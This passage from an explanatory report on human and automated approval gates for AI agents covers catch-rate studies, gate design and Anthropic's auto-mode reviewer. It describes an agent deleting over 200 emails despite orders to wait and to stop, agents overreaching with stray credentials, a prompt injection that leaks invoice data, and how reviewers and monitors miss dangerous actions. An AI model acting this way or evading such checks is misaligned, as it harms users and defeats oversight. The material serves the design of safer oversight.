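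Suppose an American shop has a similar refund assistant, and 0.5% of the refunds it proposes are wrong. A review takes 90 seconds of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, which costs $0.75. The clerk also wrongly refuses 3% of good refunds, at a cost of $5 each. Asking for approval therefore costs 0.75 + 0.995 × 0.03 × 5, or about $0.90 per refund. If the clerk catches 60% of the wrong refunds, roughly the rate Yan measured for people approving every action, asking for approval saves money on refunds above about $300. If she catches only 13.6%, a much lower rate from other research on human reviewers, the break-even point rises to about $1,320.

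| Size of refund | Expected loss without a gate | Prevented at a 60% catch rate | Prevented at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.07 |
| $500 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $0.34 |
| $5,000 | $25.00 | $15.00 | $3.40 |

With the weaker reviewer, the shop should stop requiring approval for the $500 refund, because the review costs more than the loss it prevents. The refund is still risky, so the shop needs another safeguard, such as a short delay before the money leaves. Review is still worth the cost for the $5,000 refund, but $21.60 of the expected $25 loss remains. A weak reviewer therefore leaves the shop most exposed on its largest payments, which need a firm limit that no approval can override. Any action that could cause a loss the company couldn't survive needs the same kind of limit, because a low average loss over many actions doesn't help a business that goes bankrupt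 on the first bad one.

The shop can gain more by changing which refunds it asks about. Refunds outside the 30-day window are more likely to be wrong. If 5% of them are, the break-even point for the better reviewer falls from $300 to about $30. It is then worth asking about the unusual $180 coat refund, but a routine refund of the same size can go through.

The assumed 3% for wrong refusals may be too low. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action separately let 94.1% of the necessary actions through, so they refused about 6%. Using 6% raises the break-even from $300 to roughly $350. The result is much more sensitive to *p* and *d*, which most organisations have never measured.

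The formula also leaves out the effect of prompts on one another. Every needless prompt uses up attention and can lower *d* for the rest, an effect known as approval fatigue. Suppose the clerk reviews 100 refunds of $1,000 a week and catches 60% of the wrong ones, preventing an expected $300 of losses. Her manager then adds 400 refunds of $100, and her catch rate drops to 40%. She now prevents $200 of losses on the large refunds and $80 on the small ones, so she reviews five times as many refunds and prevents $20 less. The drop to 40% is invented, but the example shows why a manager should consider how a new prompt could affect the review of existing ones before adding it "just in case."

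### The agent that was told to confirm first

Many users try to build a gate by telling the agent to ask before it acts. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had handled a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks. Yue then connected it to her larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

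Yue posted screenshots that show her ordering the agent to stop while it kept deleting (Krebs on Security, 2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction" on a large inbox. In compaction, the software generally replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Yue's instruction was part of the conversation, so the summary may have left it out. The test inbox was perhaps too small to trigger compaction, which would explain the weeks of good behaviour.

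Whatever the exact cause, the instruction worked only as long as the model had it in its context and followed it. Nothing in the mail account required Yue's approval. If the delete function had waited for her confirmation, the emails would not have been deleted, even after the agent stopped following her instruction. Her order to stop had the same weakness because it was another message that the agent could fail to follow. A stop button should cut off the agent's access to the account and work from the owner's phone.

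### Building the gate

The €180 coat refund can serve to show how a gate works from the agent's request to the final record.

The agent calls the refund tool, and the gate intercepts the call before any money moves. OWASP allows the approval step to sit either in the tool or in the downstream system. In an app that writes social media posts, for example, the approval step belongs inside the function that publishes them. A third option is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that forwards only permitted calls. In each case, only the gate should hold the credential that moves money. Otherwise the agent may find another route, as the agent at PocketOS did with a stray token.

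The gate must then detect which calls need approval. Yan built a proxy that used a language model to classify each tool by its consequences, based on the tool's description. In a simulation where the user had banned one type of action, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. Yan concluded that such a classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The proxy also classified each tool by its general abilities and ignored the amount and recipient in each call. A shop with a dozen tools can classify them by hand, write fixed rules for amounts and recipients, and treat every new tool as "ask".

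Next, the clerk sees the exact action. The gate should build this display from the call itself and the shop's own records: €180, order number, purchase date 45 days ago, policy limit 30 days, and whether the money goes back to the original card. The assistant's explanation can appear below, labeled as the assistant's. An attacker who has manipulated the assistant can then distort the explanation but not the facts above it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer, so the display should also show whether the clerk can recall the payment and for how long.

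If she clicks "approve", the gate records the amount, order and recipient, and releases only a payment that matches all three. If the assistant changes the bank account after the click, because of an error or an injected instruction, the payment no longer matches and needs a new approval. Each approval should work only once, so that the assistant cannot pay the same refund twice, and should expire after a few minutes. Just before paying, the gate should check the order again in case a colleague has already refunded it.

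If nobody answers an approval request, the gate should block the action. Otherwise, any harmful action the agent proposed at night would go through. The gate should also block actions when its own software breaks down, which engineers call failing closed. This can stop work while the approver is at lunch, so the agent should be able to queue an action, such as a refund, and carry on with other tasks. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a countdown, after which the action proceeds unless the user cancels it. That is reasonable for archiving mail but a poor choice for sending it.

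The gate also needs to handle refusals carefully, because an agent that is refused permission to pay €180 might offer store credit for the same amount or keep asking until the clerk gives in. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach. The clerk could then refuse any compensation for this order, and the gate would apply her decision to the other tools.

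For the most serious actions, the gate can require a second approver. If their errors are independent, two reviewers who each catch 60% of harmful actions together catch 84%, but two who each catch 13.6% together catch only about 25%. As with the AI Act's double check of biometric matches, the gain shrinks if both reviewers see the same evidence. The second reviewer should therefore check something different, for instance by calling the supplier to confirm a payment, using a number from the company's records. If she sees only that a colleague has approved the payment, she may check less carefully than she would alone.

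Finally, the gate keeps a log that the agent cannot change. It records the agent's request, what the clerk saw, her decision, how long she took and what the payment system did. The log helps investigators, and the shop can also use it to estimate the unknowns in the break-even rule by having a second person recheck a random sample of approved and refused refunds.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

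A company that uses agents from several suppliers would have to build much of this again for each one. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, an open specification meant to reduce that work (OWASP, 2026). According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where outside software can step in, and how safety policies work through them. A company can write a policy once and use it with different agents.

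The launch announcement, 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, lists the moments at which a hook fires, including when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The policy software then returns a verdict of allow, deny or modify before the action reaches a live system. NHIMG, a website on the security of software identities, points out that because the check comes before execution, the software can also refer the action to a person or defer it.

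The standard mainly adds a common place to put the gate. OWASP had earlier advised developers to check every request outside the model, but each developer had to work out where. The memory hook could also help against attacks like the false memory entry in Sotiropoulos's supplier-payment example, where a gate on payments alone would check only the last step.

Someone still has to decide which actions need an approval prompt, and hooks don't help if the reviewer clicks without reading. Hooks also work only on platforms that support them, so if an agent obtains a credential and runs on a platform without them, only the payment system can still block a payment. Michael Bargury, a co-creator of the standard, argued in the launch announcement that governance can't rely on "soft guardrails or wishful system prompts". His company, Zenity, sells security for AI agents, but what happened to Yue's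 inbox supports his point.

Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. Its verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate, and it specifies fail-closed handling when a policy check malfunctions. Buyers who see "ACS" in a product description should ask which of the two it means.

### Approving actions, plans, rules or samples

A gate can prompt for approval at different times, and the timing affects the number of prompts and the kind of mistake that gets through.

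| What the person approves | When | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Just before it runs | Attention fades as prompts multiply | Rare actions with large or permanent effects |
| A plan | Before the agent starts | The agent may depart from the plan | Tasks whose steps the agent can list in advance |
| A standing rule | Once, before any case arises | The rule may not fit later cases | Frequent actions with clear limits |
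| A sample of past actions | After they have run | The harm has already happened | Cheap, reversible actions |

Approving a plan replaces many prompts with one and shows how the steps fit together. A user who sees "read the customer list, then email it to this address" may spot a leak that she would miss in two separate prompts. But an agent chooses each step based on the last result, so it may depart from the plan. The gate should block any call that the plan did not include until the user approves it. People may also want checkpoints along the way. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming everything at the end.

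Standing rules seem to combine the advantages of both, since the user decides once and the software applies her decision every time. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another let a model handle some of them, and a third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

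The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the people who were asked to approve every action (an average of 10.9 instead of 18), but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent setting rules. They also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They approved most of the overreach that got through when asked, rather than allowing it with a rule.

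Yan's experiment cannot explain why they approved more, because the groups differed in several ways. But it does show that an "ask" rule postpones a decision. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking anything legitimate. Only ten of the 35 rule-setters chose it. The others' caution is understandable, because they did not know what the day would involve and the four categories were broad. A person who would never let an assistant read her bank records might still want it to find a hotel confirmation in her messages.

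Narrower rules may work better. Yan proposes that the software look for patterns in a user's approvals and suggest rules for her to confirm. If she always approves messages to one colleague, for example, the rule could allow those messages but still require approval for new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If a clerk has approved 200 refunds in a row without opening an order, the shop should check whether those refunds were right before it stops asking for her approval.

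### Loosening review in stages: Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah starts by requiring approval of each action, then moves to checking a sample of actions afterwards. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a narrow task. The system prescribes only to adults, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and doesn't cover severe acne.

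ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. From then on, doctors review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a doctor. (ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly samples, but the state also describes them as monthly.)

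The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". To leave the first stage, a system like Nolla's must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases and miss none of its hard stops, the fixed rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women or pass them on. Nolla says it also needs zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

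These conditions are better than a fixed date, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. A system that really agrees with doctors only 90% of the time would still reach 95 out of 100 about one time in 17. If none of the 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 patients without serious harm it could still be as high as 0.6%. Creams for mild acne probably cause serious harm far less often than that, so a clean record hardly tests the system's safety. Simulated patients who ought to trigger a hard stop would test it much more directly, and the state has outside auditors stress-test these safeguards.

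High agreement between reviewers and the system can also be a symptom of overreliance, so before relaxing review, a regulator should know that the reviewers would have caught a mistake. Two ways to test this are to add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, intercepting them before they reach anyone, and to have doctors choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

The target also needs a human baseline. Agreement of 95% is a good result if two dermatologists would disagree about 8% of patients, but a poor one if they would disagree about 1%. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish this comparison and the results that triggered each change of stage. An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how much the agreement rate depends on the reviewer.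 ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the system's renewals at first and with 97% after a second doctor's review. The second doctor may have corrected the first or given the system the benefit of the doubt. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own doctors made the judgements, though the state has begun an independent review.

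Moving from reviewing every action afterwards to reviewing only a sample requires stronger evidence, because a sample will miss most individual errors. If five of a month's prescriptions are harmful, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including any of them. Utah's pilot with Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, raises its standard before moving to monthly sampling. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards (Utah Office of AI Policy).

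The evidence should also come from the same kind of case. Utah originally let Doctronic's system advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets no longer counts towards antidepressants. Yue's test inbox is an example of the mistake this change avoids. By the same reasoning, a company that replaces the underlying model should return to full review, because the old results came from a different system.

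Critics object to making human review less frequent. The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites medical scholars who warn that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state's medical board has also raised concerns about how the office supervises the prescribing pilots. The worry about episodic review is justified for medicines that can do lasting harm before a monthly sample reveals the problem. Under the break-even rule, periodic review is enough for an acne cream, because the loss is usually small and patients can stop using the cream. Continuing to have two doctors review every prescription would also leave them less time for patients with suspected skin cancer.

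Utah also requires a company to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, after which the system goes back to full human review. A shop could do the same with its refund assistant by deciding in advance how many wrong refunds in a weekly sample would send every refund back to a clerk. Setting the number beforehand matters because, once the clerks have moved to other work, a manager has a strong incentive to explain away the first bad week.

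## How well people catch dangerous actions

A shop that sends every refund back to a clerk after a bad week is relying on the clerk to catch the assistant's errors. In three experiments published in 2026, people blocked an agent's harmful actions at rates from 13.6% to 76%, depending on the study and on what the reviewers saw. The break-even rule leads to opposite decisions about the same $500 refund at the two ends of that range, so a company needs to know which result its reviewers are likely to resemble.

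### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had by default asked users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic planned to replace most of these prompts with an automated reviewer and wanted to know whether the reviewer was as safe as a typical user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

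The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the figures of 800 and 6, and the other figures are calculated from them. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, or about 5%. If people and software made their errors independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

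Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which could explain some of the drop. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

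The test setting may have lowered the catch rate. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the disk, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in it mattered. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Other features of the study would tend to raise the catch rate. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the testers didn't have to answer prompts for months, as real users do. A programmer would probably catch more than 13.6% of commands that threatened her own work, though the study can't show how many more.

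Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and it doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. However, its data from real use are consistent with the result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so riskier work in the manual sessions may explain part of the difference.

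The independent developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But Willison (2026) pointed out that the automated reviewer had missed 11% of the commands, and said he would look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, Anthropic reported 93%. The company sees the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but the rate alone can't establish that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if few prompts were harmful. Telling reflexive approval from careful approval requires prompts with a known right answer, such as the swapped command.

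Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. This kind of setting was behind 80 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

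The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan arrives once per task and describes choices the user is likely to have an opinion about, so people are more willing to engage with it. But a user who rejects a plan because she prefers another design hasn't caught a dangerous action. The rejection rate also varies between tools. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a deployment of another system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

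People describe their own reviewing more favourably. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Even people who check an agent's work can be wrong about how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem or misread the evidence they had.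 A manager who saw how much activity was logged in such a session could easily mistake it for good oversight.

### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

The people in Yan's experiment were much better at catching dangerous actions than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 actions in their simulated day were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The other 11, such as booking a ride to the airport, served the day's stated goals. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the amount or the data involved.

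| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with some actions passed to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

In the automated design, a model ran eight of the actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions. Fewer prompts didn't improve their judgement here, even though overreach rose from 39% to 70% of the actions they saw.

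The user-written rules protected least because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the participant when the action came up. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their 16 "never" rules blocked 31, and their ten "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (67%). People who had to approve every action one at a time approved only 40% of the same kinds of overreach.

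Those two approval rates aren't fully comparable, since participants who disliked a type of action could ban it in advance, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% in the table counts banned actions as blocked. Late recruitment doesn't explain it either. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but among people recruited before that, the gap between the rules group and the group asked to approve every action was even larger, at 25 percentage points.

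Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They blocked less than the other groups but reported no less control. Some people also went against their earlier views when they saw a concrete request. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle eight examples. During the day, 56 prompts concerned an overreach action that matched an example the participant had marked "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons, since a particular request can look more useful than its category.

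Approving overreach is also a milder mistake than approving a command that destroys a disk. Some travellers would be glad if an assistant added $12 insurance to their trip without being asked. No participant had real money or messages at stake. The session took about 11 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over a working week.

### How a permitted step can complete a forbidden workflow

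An action may look harmless because the evidence against it lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check supplier invoices but share only the totals with an outside auditor. A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called *report.csv*. The agent then asks for permission to send *report.csv* to the auditor.

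The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request has good reason to approve it. To refuse it, she would have to know where the file's contents came from and remember that the user had allowed the auditor to see only totals.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions. The table also includes *d′*, which measures how well people tell good requests from bad ones.

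| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | *d′* | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and the full history as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
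| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last of these screens quotes the user's restriction and lists the exact transfer. Directly above the buttons, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It highlights the two earlier events that support this statement and lets the reviewer open them. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so she still has to compare it with the restriction.

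The rise in *d′* suggests that people became better at telling dangerous requests from good ones, not just more suspicious. But they also refused 14.2% of good requests with the last screen, compared with 8.3% with the first.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts lowered the count further, from 39 to 29 of 120, but the new arrangement may have made no difference. After statistical adjustment, the fall was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either screen. The evidence therefore supports showing the exact arguments, the restriction and the history more strongly than it supports any particular layout.

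The statements about consequences in this experiment were always correct. A real system would have to infer the consequences and could miss some. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who reads a confident but incomplete summary might check less than she would with no summary.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier set of studies at Microsoft Research, gives some reason for this worry. In it, 12 people used a redesigned display of what a web-browsing agent had done. They found errors faster than with the old display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

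### Why the catch rates differ so much

Catch rates vary widely with the kind of action, even within one study. Among the people in Yan's experiment who had to review every action, 79% blocked a public post about the user's travels, but only 12% blocked a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without the airport call, their average catch rate would have been 68% instead of 60%. A single catch rate for human review therefore depends heavily on which actions the researchers included.

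Wording probably matters too. Yan's participants read phrases that name the consequence, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers read commands whose effects they had to work out. But even when a prompt is in plain language, people can overlook consequences if it leaves out the history, as in the invoice example.

The number of prompts also differs, from 12 for Hossain's volunteers to more than 50 for some of Anthropic's testers. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the gap between the studies, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

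A better explanation may be how rarely the testers saw anything dangerous. They saw one planted command in a whole session, while overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study and unsafe requests made up half of those in Hossain's. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the proportion of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage check quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

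*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so both their hits and their false alarms fall. They also look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. The pattern is similar in email, where attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent, according to *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on deception.

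Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much a change in willingness to refuse could matter. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. Suppose the reviewers in the other studies refused only 3% of good actions but kept the same *d′*. The share of harmful actions they would approve is then

Φ(*z*(0.97) − *d′*),

where Φ reverses *z* and turns a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. For Hossain's shortest screen this is Φ(1.88 − 1.26), or about 73%, so people would catch 27%.

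| Study and screen | Good actions refused | Harmful actions caught | Catch rate if people refused 3% of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 5.9% | 59.6% | 47% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 8.3% | 45.0% | 27% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | 14.2% | 75.8% | 46% |

Greater reluctance to refuse could therefore explain much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 13.6%, even if people could still tell dangerous actions from safe ones equally well. The last column is only an illustration, because the calculation uses group averages and the theory's usual assumptions. It also leaves out fatigue and less careful checking, both of which would lower *d′* itself.

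Harmful actions are rare in most offices, as they were in Anthropic's study, because an agent that proposed them half the time wouldn't stay in use. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1%. A company whose agent rarely proposes harmful actions should therefore not assume that its reviewers will catch 60% or 76% of them, unless it has tested the reviewers with harmful actions appearing at a realistic rate.

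### What helps, and what it costs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "double-check" without giving them the means to do it. Developers and deployers can change how often they ask for approval, what they show users and which decision they ask them to make.

Asking people to review fewer actions may help them catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. Sending her all 125 proposed actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, including those that ran without review. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers makes that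 assumption plausible, but Yan's short session showed no gain from cutting 18 prompts to ten. Fewer prompts probably help most where people would otherwise face dozens. Every action that no longer goes to a reviewer needs another safeguard, such as a hard limit or an automated check.

**Plain consequences**

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and reviewers behave as they did in Hossain's study. With the short description, they let 5.5 harmful actions through on average, refuse about 82 good ones and spend four and a half hours. With the combined consequence, they let 2.4 through, refuse about 140 good ones and spend more than nine hours. The combined consequence therefore stops about three more harmful actions, but adds about 58 wrong refusals and almost five hours of work. That is worthwhile for large payments but not for archiving mail. With harmful requests this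 rare, reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, which would shrink both the gain in harmful actions stopped and the increase in wrong refusals.

**Review of plans.** The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plan approval more seriously than routine prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as "already showing strain" and lists plan review among the alternatives. But a plausible plan can also create misplaced trust. *Waypoint* reports that people sometimes relied on the plan so that they could review less code, assuming that the agent had followed it. In the invoice example, the plan to send totals to the auditor would have been sound. The prompt injection changed the file's contents after the user could have approved the plan, so someone or something still has to compare the result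 with the plan.

A company can try to keep reviewers alert by planting harmful requests that cannot run, as Anthropic did. The evidence that this improves detection is weak. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

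Planted requests are more clearly useful for measuring a catch rate. If the true rate is near 50%, a shop needs about 100 planted refunds to estimate it within ten percentage points, which takes 20 weeks at five a week. Planting more each week would shorten the test, but it would also make bad refunds more common than in ordinary work, so the clerks would look more vigilant than they normally are.

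## Automated reviewers in place of routine human approval

An automated reviewer is a second model that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. It is easier to test than a human reviewer because a company can run thousands of planted actions past it without making it more alert. Anthropic added one, called auto mode, to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 and has since made it the default. In Anthropic's experiment, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%.

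### How auto mode decides whether an action may run

Each action the agent proposes goes through a fixed sequence of checks, and many actions never reach the reviewing model.

1. The software applies any rules the user or company has written to allow an action, forbid it or always ask. It ignores rules that would allow almost anything, such as one that lets every Python command run, because the most dangerous commands would then skip review.
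2. It lets the agent read and search files and edit most files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter is a model that answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
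4. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If the second look also ends in a block, the agent learns why and may try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The last step needs a user to be there to answer. In March, the software ended any unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working.

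The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, since an agent might persuade the reviewer to allow a deletion by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" it. It also removes tool results, such as the text of web pages, because prompt injections arrive that way. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't see the page, but it can see that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

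Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the reviewer do worse on a set of overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing tool results keeps the reviewer from checking facts that appear only in them. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer may not know whose job it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this with a similar reviewer in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Even when the request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewer approved 60% of the cancellations that broke this rule when it couldn't see tool results, compared with 4% when it could. None of the tool results contained a prompt injection, so the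 test didn't measure how much protection removing them gives.

The reviewer's default rules cover four groups of actions: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too general, for example, because it doesn't name the branch the agent may overwrite.

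Sending code or secrets to an outside destination belongs to a smaller category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and companies can add their own absolute prohibitions. The model still has to recognise these actions. In March it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

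### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for the first filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test in March 2026 | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Leaks missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

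The second stage looks only at actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one the filter missed. In these tests it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the overeager ones.

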